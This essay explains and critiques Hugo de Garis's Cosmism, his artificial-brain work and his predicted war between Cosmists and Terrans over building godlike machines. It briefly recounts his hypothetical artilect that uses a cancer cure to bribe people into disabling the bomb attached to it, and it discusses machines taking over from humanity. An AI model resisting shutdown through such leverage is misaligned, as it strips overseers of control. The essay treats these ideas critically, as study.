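# Hugo de Garis's Cosmism: the belief that humanity should build godlike machines even at the risk of extinction

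## Hugo de Garis and the terms he coined

Cosmism is the belief that humanity should build machines of godlike intelligence despite the risk that they will wipe humanity out. Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher in artificial intelligence (AI), named its supporters Cosmists in 1989. He expected research like his own to make such machines possible during the 21st century. He also thought that the question of whether to build them would split humanity into hostile camps, and he wanted people to start debating it decades in advance. An older Russian philosophical movement is also called Cosmism.

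### Career

Born in Sydney in 1947, de Garis studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics, then left for England in his early twenties because he felt Australia had no use for intellectuals. He tutored Cambridge undergraduates in mathematics, moved to Belgium, worked for years in the computer industry and grew bored with it. At 40 he went back to university, and in 1992 he received a doctorate in AI from the Université Libre de Bruxelles. The fullest account of these years is his own. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a book manuscript he circulated freely, includes a chapter on his life and work so that readers could judge whether to believe him.

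From 1993 he worked at ATR, a telecommunications research institute near Kyoto, on an artificial brain, the project that made his name. He then took the project to Starlab, a research laboratory in Brussels, and won a million-dollar grant from the Brussels government to build a brain for a small robot. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. The manuscript reflects this change, since its title page gives his address as Utah State University while its second chapter still describes him as working in Brussels. He stayed at Utah State until 2006, then held professorships at Wuhan and Xiamen universities in China and directed the China-Brain Project at Xiamen. He retired in late 2010.

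### How the brain-building machine worked

De Garis called his method evolutionary engineering, which means building a system through repeated mutation, testing and selection instead of designing it. In the simplest example, from his doctoral work, he connected each of 16 artificial neurons to itself and to all the others, making 256 connections. An artificial neuron multiplies each incoming signal by a weight and adds up the results. He wrote each connection's weight as eight binary digits, so a string of 2,048 digits described a whole network.

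He then had the computer generate a population of random strings, say a hundred, and build the network that each one described. Each network drove a pair of simulated stick legs, and the computer measured how far the legs walked. It kept the strings that produced the best walkers, discarded the rest, and made "children" by copying the kept strings with a few digits flipped at random or with sections swapped between two parents. After hundreds of rounds the legs walked quite well, although nobody had worked out which weights would make them walk.

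For de Garis this was the great strength of the method. Selection acts only on how well a system performs, so the inside of the system can grow more complicated than any engineer could design or understand. (The same fact later gives the opponents of artilects one of their arguments.)

De Garis went on from walking legs to a simulated four-legged creature called Lizzy, with one network for each behaviour, others that detected signals, and others that chose between actions. He thought that enough of these modules joined together would deserve to be called a brain, but the simulation already ran noticeably slower with only a dozen. In 1992 an electronic engineer told him about field programmable gate arrays, chips that the user can rewire repeatedly by sending in a string of binary digits. De Garis saw that this string could itself evolve, so evolution could run in the chip at electronic speed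 instead of in slow software.

The result was the CAM-Brain Machine. CAM stands for "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes its state at each time step according to its own state and those of its neighbours. With the right rules, trails of cells grow through the grid like nerve fibres and then carry signals. De Garis needed about 60,000 such rules for his three-dimensional version. In 1996 a student, Felix Gers, found a much simpler model that would fit on the chips available then, and Michael Korkin, an engineer in Colorado, built the hardware.

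De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara described how the CAM-Brain Machine worked in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (2000). In about a second, the machine grew tens of thousands of networks, each with about 1,000 neurons, and scored them on a task a person had specified. It stored the highest-scoring one in memory as a finished module and could then start on the next. People had to decide how to connect the modules into a larger system, which the machine could run fast enough to steer a robot.

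### What it was meant to achieve and what it achieved

In the early 1990s most researchers in the field worked with networks of tens or hundreds of neurons. When de Garis announced in 1993 that he would build a brain with a billion neurons by 2001, colleagues laughed at him. He put the target in the title of *The Evolutionary Engineering of a Billion Neuron Artificial Brain by 2001* (1995). In a December 1997 project notice, *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, his group expected to have both the machine and a brain architecture of 10,000 modules by the end of 1998.

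The first machine reached ATR in 1999 with faults still in it. The manufacturer had stopped selling the chips, and Korkin had to fight for the remaining stock and then test the chips himself. Proper experiments began only in mid-2000.

The published neuron counts for the CAM-Brain Machine are capacities, the number of neurons that the machine could hold and update if someone filled it. De Garis and his co-authors gave 40 million neurons in 32,000 modules in 2000, and de Garis and Korkin (2002), in *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)*, gave 75 million. In early 2001 four machines existed, but nobody had filled one. De Garis's small team in Brussels was still evolving modules one at a time, mostly for recognising patterns; one task was to detect whether a line was moving up or down. Some modules failed to evolve at all. The team had no theory to guide it, and de Garis called the work a black art.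 He conceded that he had no artificial brain to show and that the huge job of designing one still lay ahead.

He defended the result by saying that 75 million is "only one order of magnitude off" a billion. That is a fair point about hardware, and going from 16 neurons to a machine with room for 75 million in about a decade was a real engineering achievement. The larger shortfall was that he had promised a brain, and in the year he had named he had a fast machine for making parts and a small number of parts. The 2002 paper with Korkin was his last on the project.

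The China-Brain Project was de Garis's second, smaller attempt to build an artificial brain. In the conference paper *The Artilect War*, which has the same title as the manuscript, de Garis (2008) put the project's budget at 3 million RMB (then roughly $436,000) over four years from early 2008. He planned a brain of 15,000 evolved modules, less than a quarter of the 64,000 that the earlier machine had room for. The project had barely begun when he described it, and he retired before the four years were up.

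De Garis said that if he failed to build an artificial brain, it need not matter for Cosmism, because others would succeed. He seems right, since his forecast depends on the shrinking of electronic components and on progress in neuroscience, not on anything he built himself. But he also argued that people should listen to him because a professional brain builder sees further than most, and his record weakens that argument, especially when he predicts dates.

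### The sequence of texts

The ideas are older than de Garis's brain-building work. His 1989 *AI Magazine* article *What If AI Succeeds?* already used the word "artilect" and predicted that one question would dominate the politics of the 21st century: who or what is to be the dominant species on the planet? He called for a world conference on the subject.

In May 1989 de Garis wrote a companion piece for philosophers, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), which appeared the following year. In it he compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about what splitting the atom would lead to. He imagined a worldwide ban on artilects, asked whether it should last for ever, and predicted a conflict "on a planetary and military scale" between "Cosmists" and their opponents, whom he then called "Terras". At the time, the networks on his own computer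 had at most 16 neurons, and he did not infer the danger from anything his machines had done.

In the paper, de Garis also described a possible way out. Space technology might allow whole populations of Cosmists to move to a distant planet, build their artilects there and live with the consequences, although he thought that some politicians would find even this too risky. *Wired* magazine interviewed him in August 1997, and Hal Finney, a computer scientist, summarised the interview for a mailing list in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997). In this version, the Cosmists flee into space to build their machines, the Terrans pursue them, intending to destroy them, and the Cosmists have to arm themselves as fast as they can. Finney also noted that de Garis was then working on a brain of a million neurons, and remarked that he had some way to go before his machines took over.

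In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis expanded the scenario into a full argument. It has a chapter of reasons for each side, a chapter on the war, a discussion of eight ways in which catastrophe might not happen, and a long glossary. After about ten years of presenting both cases without choosing, he also sided with the Cosmists in it, though with misgivings. The resulting book appeared in 2005 under the same main title, with a subtitle describing a bitter controversy between Cosmists and Terrans.

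The 2008 paper condenses all this into eleven pages for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis. Its main change is to add a third camp, made up of people who would rather merge with machines. De Garis mentions them only "in passing" in the manuscript's opening chapter, where humanity splits into two camps. The 2008 paper gives them a name and a short section of arguments.

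### The terms

"Artilect" is short for "artificial intellect". In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis uses the word for a machine of godlike intelligence, trillions of trillions of times above the human level. In the 1990 paper, he had defined artilects as machines that can redesign themselves by making random changes and keeping those that work. He accepted there that people would build intelligent machines that stayed obedient, but he did not count them as artilects. Artilects are uncontrollable by the 1990 definition, so a reader who thinks engineers could keep very capable machines under control disagrees with him about which machines people will build.

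The enormous multiple comes from a comparison of bit rates, the number of elementary switching operations that a brain or a machine performs each second. In the 2008 paper de Garis took 100 billion neurons, 10,000 connections for each and 10 signals a second through each connection:

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ operations a second for a human brain.

De Garis estimated that a hand-held device storing one bit on every atom, and flipping each bit in a quadrillionth of a second, would perform 10⁴⁰ flips per second. That is 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) times the brain's rate, and the ratio rises to 10³⁶ for a computer the size of an asteroid. These ratios measure switching speed, which de Garis conceded is not the same as intelligence. By his estimate, the best supercomputers of 2008 were close to the brain's rate but still nowhere near human intelligence. Engineers lacked knowledge of how the brain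 uses its circuits, which he expected neuroscience to supply.

A Cosmist favours building artilects and accepts the risk that they will wipe out humanity. De Garis reasons that anyone who decides to build one accepts this risk, because nobody could be certain how an artilect would treat people. A Cosmist therefore need not want or expect human extinction. A Terran opposes building artilects, believing that the risk should never be taken and that only a world without artilects keeps it at zero. A Cyborg, with a capital letter, wants to become an artilect by adding machine parts to their own brain. The manuscript's glossary leaves open whether Cyborgs are a separate camp or a branch of the Cosmists.

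De Garis uses "species dominance" to mean the question of whether humans or artilects should be the dominant species, which divides all the camps he named. He thought this question would dominate politics this century, as the question of who should own capital dominated it in the last.

The "artilect war" is the war de Garis predicts between two human groups, the Cosmists and the Terrans, in the second half of the century. He calls a war between people and the machines themselves a "species dominance war" and gives humanity no chance of winning it, which is why his Terrans would rather fight the artilect war. "Gigadeath" means deaths in the billions, the toll he expects from an artilect war, though in the manuscript he sometimes also uses the word for extermination by the artilects.

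De Garis acknowledged in the manuscript that these names favour the Cosmists. He wrote that he was a Cosmist and had chosen them on purpose, because labels shape concepts and concepts shape what people choose. He had done something similar in the 1980s, when he campaigned for what he called men's liberation, using a vocabulary he had invented and making more than 150 appearances in the European media. He credited that campaign with teaching him that he could push a new ideology.

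The slant is clearest in the glossary, where Cosmists see the "big picture" and Terrans "don't or don't want to". "Terran", from the Latin for earth, makes wanting to keep humanity alive sound narrow-minded. The 1990 paper already called the Terras provincial, but it named the Cosmists for a more neutral reason, which was that their machines would probably leave Earth for the cosmos. By 2001 the name had come to describe the breadth of the Cosmists' thinking.

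## The Cosmist case for building artilects

De Garis explains why he sides with the Cosmists by telling a story about bacteria. A visitor with godlike technology comes to Earth three billion years ago, when all life is single-celled. The visitor alters the DNA of every bacterium so that none of their descendants can ever evolve into many-celled creatures, which means there will be no plants, no animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. De Garis asks whether that would be a tragedy and clearly expects the answer yes, although he points out that many-celled creatures went on to eat bacteria in vast numbers.

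In the analogy, people are now the bacteria, and anyone who stops artilects from being built is the visitor. Nobody can say what the world would lose, because people could no more appreciate an artilect's equivalent of the Ninth than a mouse could study general relativity.

The story is effective because its readers owe their existence to the earlier transition, so it is awkward for them to wish that somebody had prevented it. But it doesn't fully support de Garis's case, which needs an example of a species whose extinction was worth it. Bacteria suffered enormous losses but survived the rise of many-celled life, and they still live almost everywhere, including inside animals. The visitor's intervention is also permanent, as human extinction would be, whereas a later generation could lift a ban on artilects.

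In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis sets out the full case as six arguments, starting with the one he finds most powerful. In the 2008 paper he cuts each to a few lines. Some of the arguments are reasons to build artilects, while others are only predictions that people will build them regardless of what anyone thinks. He partly acknowledges this difference when he calls the economic and military arguments "passive", meaning that they will take effect almost by default, even if Cosmist intellectuals put little effort into them.

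### Reasons to build

The "big picture" argument starts from how small human life is. People live for about 80 years in a universe billions of years old, on a planet that circles one of 200 billion stars in one of billions of galaxies. De Garis thinks human extinction would not matter on the scale of the galaxy. Artilects could take part in what happens on that scale. They could live indefinitely, leave the Earth easily and spend billions of years finding out how the universe works.

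The Cosmist argument rests mainly on the claim that artilects could know and do many worthwhile things that people never will, since human insignificance alone is no reason to build anything. This claim is the most serious part of the Cosmist case, and a reader can find it appealing without sharing de Garis's low opinion of human life.

It is hard to reconcile with another of his beliefs, though. Because physics and chemistry are the same everywhere, he considers it almost certain that countless other civilisations have evolved and built artilects. He explains why people have met no aliens by suggesting that these artilects may be all around us and that people are too stupid to notice. If he is right, the universe already has artilects and would lose very little if Earth failed to add more. Elsewhere in the manuscript he speculates that few civilisations survive the attempt to build them.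 That would make artilects rarer and humanity's failure to build them more serious, but it would also make the attempt more dangerous.

He also suspects that intelligent people will be more open to the Cosmist view. As evidence, he recalls that university graduates filled the youth hostels when he was young and travelling cheaply. He concedes that this is a guess, and even if he is right, the argument's appeal to intelligent people would not show that it is sound.

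The next argument, "scientific religion," is that Cosmism could satisfy the religious impulses of people whose knowledge of science stops them from accepting the traditional faiths. De Garis thought this might be one of Cosmism's strongest attractions.

With the "building artilect gods" argument, de Garis tries to show why the project could attract people enough to risk everything for it. He describes a machine made from the material of an asteroid, with sensors all over its surface. It runs evolutionary experiments on some parts of itself, checks the results with other parts and absorbs whatever works. It turns one chemical element into another, sends pieces of itself away to fetch more matter, and uses each new discovery in physics to rebuild itself. The machine sets its own tests, but otherwise follows the same cycle of mutation, testing and selection that he had used on his simulated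 stick legs.

In the 2008 paper, de Garis describes an artilect as the next step up the evolutionary ladder and says humanity's destiny is to be the stepping stone to it. But evolution has no such ladder. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces successfully, and today's bacteria are as much its products as people are. So a Cosmist cannot use evolution to show that artilects would be higher beings, and has to show instead that what they could do is valuable. De Garis bases that value on the scale of what they could do.

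### The arithmetic of a godlike machine

De Garis estimated that the human brain performs 10¹⁶ bit flips a second and that a hand-held artilect could perform 10⁴⁰. He rounded the second figure up from 10³⁹, the rate for an apple-sized object with about 10²⁴ atoms, each flipping one bit every femtosecond (a quadrillionth of a second). For larger machines, he multiplied the same rate per atom by a larger number of atoms.

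| Machine | Text | Bit flips per second | Multiple of the brain's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-held artilect | de Garis, 2008 paper | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ |
| Asteroid-sized artilect | de Garis, 2008 paper | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ |
| Asteroid-sized artilect | de Garis, 2001 manuscript | 10⁵⁵ | 10³⁹ |
| Artilect of 10⁵⁰ atoms | de Garis, 2001 manuscript | 10⁶⁵ | 10⁴⁹ |

De Garis's asteroid is smaller in the later text. A rate of 10⁵⁵ flips a second needs 10⁴⁰ atoms, while 10⁵² needs only 10³⁷, and he does not explain the change. In a short essay from the same year as the manuscript, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) put the number of atoms in an asteroid at a trillion trillion trillion, or 10³⁶. At one flip per femtosecond, that makes 10⁵¹ flips a second, but he again gave 10⁵⁵. The numbers are so large that an error of ten thousand times barely weakens his case, but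 it suggests that he meant the figures more to impress readers than to give an accurate estimate.

In the manuscript, de Garis converts the larger figure into human lifetimes. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain performs roughly 10²⁵ bit flips in a lifetime. A machine performing 10⁵⁵ a second would do as much processing every second as 10³⁰ human lifetimes. He also supposes that ten billion people double what humanity knows in ten years. He puts their combined processing over that time at about 10³⁵ flips, and the asteroid would do 10²⁰ times as much in one second.

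He also claims that an artilect would think far faster than a person. Nerve signals travel at a few hundred metres a second at most, while electronic signals can travel about a million times faster, close to the speed of light. An artilect no cleverer than a person could therefore do the work of a four-year doctorate in about 30 seconds. This holds for a small machine, but he has in mind asteroids hundreds of kilometres across. These are about a million times wider than a brain, so a signal would take about as long to cross one as a nerve signal takes to cross a head. Small regions of the asteroid could think very fast, but the whole machine could not combine their results any faster than a brain can.

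### What the arithmetic assumes

De Garis did not think the chips of his day could reach these rates. He relied on several technology forecasts, and by 2026 the most important of them had either failed or not yet come true.

De Garis expected engineers to store one bit on every atom by about 2020. He got the date by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, until components reached the size of atoms. Physicists at IBM did store a bit on a single holmium atom in 2017, but they needed a scanning tunnelling microscope and a temperature close to absolute zero. The forecast failed, because memory chips on sale in 2026 still use many thousands of atoms for each bit. Ordinary computers are also far from femtosecond switching. Their processors run at around five billion cycles a second, some 200,000 times too slow, and that speed has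 risen only modestly since the mid-2000s.

Even if engineers could build such a dense and fast device, heat would be a problem. As de Garis explains, the physicist Rolf Landauer discovered in the 1960s that a computer must give off heat whenever it destroys information. Ordinary circuits destroy it constantly. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, nobody can tell which of three possible pairs of inputs produced it. The minimum heat for each lost bit is only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. But a hand-held device that lost 10⁴⁰ bits a second would explode, as de Garis says, because it would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

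His solution was reversible computing. A reversible gate has as many outputs as inputs, so the inputs can always be recovered from the outputs. The computer computes an answer, copies it, and then runs backwards to its starting state without having destroyed any information. This takes about twice as long, but in principle it produces almost no heat. He considered this one of the greatest discoveries of the 20th century, because circuits that stay cool could fill a solid block instead of lying flat on a chip, and he saw no limit in principle to the size of the block.

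Chips have gained some depth since then, and flash memory now stacks hundreds of layers of cells. But reversible computing had only reached small experimental chips by 2026. In the designs engineers have tried, a reversible circuit also wastes more energy the faster it runs, so it is hard to see how one could switch every femtosecond, as he assumed, and still stay cool.

De Garis's boldest assumption was that a quantum computer with N qubits does 2ᴺ calculations at once. He inferred this because a qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so N qubits can be in a combination of all 2ᴺ possible strings of N digits. An asteroid-sized quantum computer would have about 10⁴⁰ qubits, so he concluded that his already enormous estimates of computing power were far too small.

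De Garis was wrong to write that a quantum computer needs a single test where an ordinary one must try every possibility in turn, and better engineering will not make his claim true. Measuring N qubits gives one string of N digits and loses the rest of the combination they held. A quantum computer beats an ordinary one only when a programmer can make the wrong answers cancel out, which is possible for some problems, such as factoring large numbers. Theorists had already proved in the 1990s that a single test is not enough. A quantum computer needs on the order of a thousand steps to search a million unsorted possibilities, which is still far fewer than an ordinary computer needs.

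Quantum computers have grown from the 7 qubits de Garis reported in 2001 to more than a thousand, though errors still limit what they can do. In the 2008 paper, he expected topological quantum computers, a type designed to resist such errors, to make the technology practical "soon". Microsoft announced a chip in 2025 that it said contained topological qubits, but other physicists disputed the claim.

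These failures do limited damage to Cosmism, because de Garis only needed artilects to be possible before the end of the century. Even a trillionth of the rate he gave for a hand-held machine would be a trillion times the brain's. The failures do weaken his claim that the gargantuan numbers follow from known trends, because he relied on a chain of forecasts, each useful only if the one before it came true.

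### Why a bit rate is not intelligence

A bit rate does not measure what a machine's switching achieves. A computer that repeatedly increments and resets a counter may have the same bit rate as one that is proving theorems. Since 2022 the fastest supercomputers have performed more than 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, each involving many bit flips, which puts them at least a hundred times above de Garis's figure for the brain. Researchers use them to simulate climates and nuclear weapons, and running a climate simulation faster does not make it a mind.

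De Garis's CAM-Brain Machine, by his account, updated about 130 billion cells a second and did the work of 10,000 personal computers, but he still did not know how to make a brain with it.

Colleagues accused de Garis of assuming that enough memory and speed would produce intelligence by themselves. In his essay, he called them only prerequisites. He replied at more length in the manuscript, arguing that people are intelligent and conscious, yet each grows from a single fertilised cell out of the molecules in their mother's food. He concluded that nature already assembles matter into minds, and that scientists can copy the process once they understand it. He gave the same answer to the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that a conscious mind needs more than computation. De Garis allowed that Penrose might be right, but said scientists would eventually find the extra ingredient in the brain,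 whatever it was.

De Garis expected neuroscience to make rapid progress once engineers could build molecule-sized robots and send them into the brain to see how its circuits work. Brain builders like him would copy each principle as soon as neuroscientists discovered it. He also expected an eventual "intelligence theory" that would explain why Einstein was cleverer than most people. Researchers could then plot intelligence against the brain features that correlated with it, such as the number of connections per neuron, and extrapolate beyond the human range.

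The appeal to nature is convincing only up to the level of human intelligence. Human brains show that matter can think as well as a person does, but not that it can think a trillion trillion times better, or even that "a trillion trillion times better" means anything. For that, de Garis extrapolates from a trend within the narrow range of human ability, which is poor evidence about what happens so far outside it. More connections might help only up to a point. One of his more modest arguments avoids this problem by claiming that a machine with only human abilities would still be formidable if it ran a million times faster or existed in a million copies.

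The tools he was counting on have not arrived. In 2024 neuroscientists published a map of all the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly, about 140,000 neurons, but they made it from thin slices of a dead brain, without any molecular robots. AI improved in a way he did not foresee. Engineers trained very large networks on huge amounts of text and other data, and borrowed little from neuroscience beyond the basic idea of an artificial neuron. So he was wrong about what was holding the field back. His error is not reassuring for his opponents, because it means machines can become much more capable before anyone understands the brain.

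### Predictions that nobody will stop it

De Garis counts "human striving" among his active arguments, though it is mostly a prediction. He argues that apes and early humans who explored their surroundings learned faster and were more likely to survive. Someone had to be the first to discover that arsenic is poisonous, but the neighbours learned from it. As a result, he thinks, people are curious by nature and will build artilects for the same reason that Edmund Hillary climbed Everest. In the 2008 paper, de Garis writes that not building them would run counter to human nature.

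De Garis also expects that by late in the century everyone will be well fed, most people will speak English, and a world government will have ended arms spending. He thinks people will then be bored and need a great new goal, and that building artilects will be the obvious one. This is at least a reason to build them, since a person might think that humanity needs a difficult project to live well, but it does not show that the project has to be this one.

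Evolution also gave people fear, which weakens the appeal to human nature. De Garis acknowledges this when he discusses the war, in which he expects most people to side with the Terrans. People also don't always act on their curiosity. One of his correspondents mentioned that several nations had just called for a ban on cloning research. Many countries went on to outlaw human cloning, and a quarter of a century later there is no confirmed case of it.

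The "economic momentum" argument is better, because it describes a mechanism. De Garis imagines conversational computers for lonely people, robots that do the housework, and teaching machines that adapt to each pupil. Each new model sells because it is a bit cleverer than the last. Millions of people earn their living from these products, and the heads of the companies, with their fortunes and pride at stake, make the machines seem "warm and fuzzy" to keep the public calm. He calls the process "creeping Cosmism". Almost every institution wants its computers to be a little smarter to solve some particular problem, so nobody has to decide to build an artilect.

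De Garis's figures for the size of this industry are less careful. In the manuscript, he expects brain-based computers to be worth about a trillion dollars a year by 2020. In the essay, he expects the world to spend hundreds of trillions of dollars a year on them within 10 to 20 years. World economic output when he wrote it was a little over 30 trillion dollars a year.

De Garis thinks the "military momentum" argument is even stronger. He points to the Soviet satellite launch of 1957, which so alarmed the Americans that they created the agency now called DARPA, which later funded much of the country's AI research. He expects the United States and China to be the next rivals, with neither able to stop making its weapons more intelligent because neither can be sure the other will stop. He argues that public pressure might slow companies but would only make military work more secret, and that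 the laboratories would protect their Cosmist researchers. In 2001 he thought the rivalry might fade if China became a democracy within a decade or two. By 2008 he simply stated that China would overtake the United States as the century's dominant power and that hostility between them would grow.

This argument depends on a world of rival states, while the forecast about boredom depends on a world government and an end to arms spending. Rivalry and boredom could push people towards artilects one after the other, but not at the same time.

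Even if both kinds of momentum are as powerful as de Garis says, that would not make it right to build artilects. He ends his chapter on technology by saying that "can does not imply ought", and neither does "will". A Terran could accept everything he says about companies and armies and conclude that opponents should start early. His predictions would support Cosmism only if stopping were impossible, because there would then be no point in trying. But he does not believe it is impossible. He calls the rise of the artilect "probably" inevitable, and he says he wrote the manuscript so that humanity could choose to stop the Cosmists before they got too far.

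### What a Cosmist accepts

De Garis does not claim in any of the six arguments that artilects would do anything for people. He does expect great benefits from the simpler machines of the next few decades, which would take over boring and dangerous work, and he cites them as a reason not to halt research now. But a Terran who wanted to ban only machines above a certain level could enjoy those benefits too. When he mentions an artilect that cures cancer, it offers the cure to bribe people into disconnecting a bomb they have attached to it. The case for building artilects therefore rests on the value of the artilects themselves, which the Cosmist has to weigh against the danger to everyone alive.

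A Cosmist accepts the risk of human extinction but does not want it to happen. De Garis asks his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk" that they might decide to wipe people out. A Cosmist can hope that the artilects will treat people kindly, or lose interest in the Earth and leave. De Garis says that the chance of extermination "may be remote", but he never estimates it, and his definition sets no level of risk at which a Cosmist would have to give up on building artilects.

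De Garis's personal view goes further than the definition. In the essay, he writes that the extinction of humanity would be a lesser tragedy than never building artilects, and admits that this sounds monstrous. This doesn't mean he wants extinction, but it does imply that no risk of it is too high, because if never building artilects is the worse outcome, building them is the better choice even when extinction is certain to follow.

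In the manuscript, de Garis asked himself whether he would continue if he knew for certain that billions of people would die. He answered that his "cold Cosmist side" would push ahead but his human side found the idea repulsive, and he left the question open.

The most fanatical Cosmist leaders de Garis imagines have no such doubts. They are former industrialists, scientists and philosophers with powerful egos, and they would willingly trade a billion human lives for one artilect. They accept the deaths as a known consequence rather than a risk they hope to avoid, though even they do not want people dead for its own sake.

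De Garis insists that he is not one of them. Yet in the essay he says the first true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings, and by that measure a billion lives is almost nothing. Anyone who accepts this valuation and still refuses the trade needs a further reason, such as a rule against killing people for a greater good. De Garis gives no such rule and says only that the thought of so many deaths horrifies him.

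## Cosmism as a religion, and how sincerely de Garis held it

De Garis can value an artilect above all of humanity because he thinks of it as a god. In the 2001 manuscript, he writes that the prospect of building godlike creatures fills him with religious awe, and that this awe keeps him working despite the consequences he fears. He calls Cosmism a "scientist's religion" that offers awe and purpose without contradicting science.

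### A god that people can build

De Garis dismisses existing religious beliefs as prescientific superstitions, including life after death, virgin births, miracles and the creation of the world in six days. He has read that there are 5,000 to 10,000 cultures and that virtually all of them invented their own gods, with beliefs that often contradict each other. Like most atheists, he takes this as a sign that the gods are fictions. He also takes it as a sign that nearly everyone, including himself, hungers for some kind of religion.

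His own hunger grew as people around him died. He was in his fifties when he wrote the manuscript, and many of his friends were men in their sixties. His second wife had died of lung cancer about a year earlier, at 62. He read a lot about why cells age and concluded that death is a program written into DNA, which biologists might learn to rewrite within a century. That would probably be too late for him, since he expected to live another 30 or 40 years.

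De Garis's feeling for astronomy was closer to worship. He owned many books of galaxy photographs and liked to stare at them, wishing for a three-dimensional image big enough to fill his living room. He thought such images were coming and would spread what he calls "space consciousness", a sense of how huge the universe is and how little human lives matter in it. He imagines a viewer zooming in from a whole galaxy to a star, a planet, a park and a young couple having a picnic, then through the skin of the man's hand to a single quark, the limit of human knowledge.

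A person can feel all this without wanting to build anything. De Garis brings in the artilect because it could explore every one of those scales itself, and because people could build it. He finds it worthier of worship than the traditional gods because it is compatible with science, and he adds that it is "real, in the sense that it is achievable". But nobody has built an artilect, so his believers still need faith, in the success of an engineering project rather than the existence of a god. Cosmism is compatible with science in the weak sense that it may break no known law of nature, but that is not scientific evidence for it.

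De Garis is frank about his less lofty motives. Helping to build a god would make him feel powerful, and he wanted to leave something behind when he died, as the pharaohs left their pyramids. He says he understands why men become monks, though he thinks they waste their lives on fictions. He was deeply moved when he first thought of Cosmism as a scientific religion.

De Garis expected Cosmism to be strong enough to direct people's lives, and compared it with early Islam, which he credited with giving the Arabs the energy to conquer North Africa. He knew he would not live to see an artilect, so he hoped to be "the dream's prophet" and inspire later generations to build one. Since he considered himself neither a poet nor a playwright, he invited artists to convey the feeling better than he could.

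Cosmism offers little comfort for the deaths that made de Garis think about religion. It can't bring back his wife or save him from dying. The god he has in mind need not care about its worshippers, and he says that an artilect talking to a person would be like a person talking to a rock. Cosmism gives him a purpose and a sense of taking part in something much larger than himself. Many people find these in religion, but they usually find consolation there too.

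### Whether anyone has a duty to build artilects

De Garis came closest to calling it a duty to build godlike machines in his 1990 paper. He asked, without answering, whether one could argue that mankind had a "moral duty" to start the next major phase of evolution, and whether refusing would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale.

In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis writes that Cosmists will see building artilects as humanity's destiny, and says in his own voice that it would be a "cosmic tragedy" if humanity chose never to build them. Neither word implies a duty. A person can regret that artilects will never exist without thinking that anyone was obliged to build them.

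"Deicide", the killing of a god, is a much stronger word. Terrans call Cosmists monsters who would kill their own species, and de Garis uses "deicide" to give Cosmists an equally harsh reply, that Terrans are monsters who kill gods. But the two accusations are not equal, because the people a Cosmist puts at risk are already alive. An artilect that nobody has built has no life to lose, so refusing to build it kills no one, just as a couple who decide not to have a child have not killed one.

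The accusation would make more sense once an artilect existed. A correspondent suggested to de Garis that an artilect be put in front of a mirror and destroyed if it recognised itself. De Garis replied that many Cosmists would consider this murder, and complained that the correspondent did not recognise "silicon rights". A Terran could agree that artilects would have such rights and still conclude that people should avoid making a machine they would have no right to destroy.

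Speaking for himself, de Garis thinks brain builders have a moral duty to warn the public while there is still time to react, because they see the danger before anyone else. He wants humanity to be able to stop the Cosmists if most people choose to. In his February 2001 essay, he likewise wrote that machines would probably overtake people this century if humanity "chooses to allow it".

This freedom is compatible with a duty to build, because people can have the right to make a wrong choice. But it makes his talk of destiny puzzling, since a destiny that people may vote against is more like a hope. His commitment to the vote is also weaker than it looks. In the manuscript, he says his "true goal" is to see humanity, "or at least" a part of it, go Cosmist and succeed in building artilects. If a part of humanity did so on Earth, those who had voted against it would face the same danger as those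 who had voted for it. He supports people's right to be warned more clearly than their right to have the Cosmists obey the vote.

De Garis writes that in one sense he chooses to promote Cosmism, but in another he has no choice because its arguments are too strong for him. This sounds like a religious calling. Someone may feel unable to refuse a calling without believing that everyone else must follow it. That fits a religion based on awe, since nobody can be obliged to feel awe.

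### From Cosmism to deism

Ten years later, in *From cosmism to deism*, de Garis (2011) argued that a god might already exist. Deists believe that an intelligent being designed and made the universe, and theists also believe that this being cares about individual people. De Garis found theism ridiculous but was open to deism, and he thought the coming of artilects made deism much more plausible.

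De Garis begins with the physicist Alan Guth, who had worked out mathematically how someone might create a new universe. If a human can conceive of making one, de Garis reasons, an artilect might be able to do it. He then returns to his idea that other civilisations may have built artilects long ago, since by his estimate a trillion trillion stars are billions of years older than the Sun. Those artilects may have made universes, and ours could be one of them. If so, the artilect that designed it would fit the definition of a deity.

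De Garis adds two arguments that do not depend on artilects. The first is that if some physical constants were even slightly different, there would be no matter or life, so perhaps somebody chose them. The second, which he calls the "mathematical principle", is that physicists keep finding deep mathematics in nature. For example, the known particles fall into families that mathematicians had already described for unrelated reasons. To him, this suggests that a mathematician designed the universe.

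None of this shows that a creator is likely. Artilects would have to be possible, be able to make universes, and want to make them. De Garis assumes that an artilect in another universe could have designed this one. He mentions two other explanations for the constants. There may be a vast number of universes with different laws, in which case people naturally find themselves in one where they can live. Or, as many string theorists hope, only one set of laws may be mathematically consistent. If they are right, a designer would have had no laws to choose between, which removes the reason for thinking somebody chose them.

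The biologist Richard Dawkins objects that a being able to create the universe would have to be at least as complex as the universe, and would need explaining in turn. De Garis agrees about the complexity but doesn't think this is a reason to reject the idea. Physicists were delighted to find nuclei inside atoms and quarks inside nuclei, he says, and should be equally pleased to find another layer above the universe. However, physicists accepted quarks because of experiments, and de Garis admits he does not know how people could ever learn about a universe with different laws. He proposes a science called "hyper-physics" to study the whole branching tree of universes, and suspects that only artilects will be clever enough to do it.

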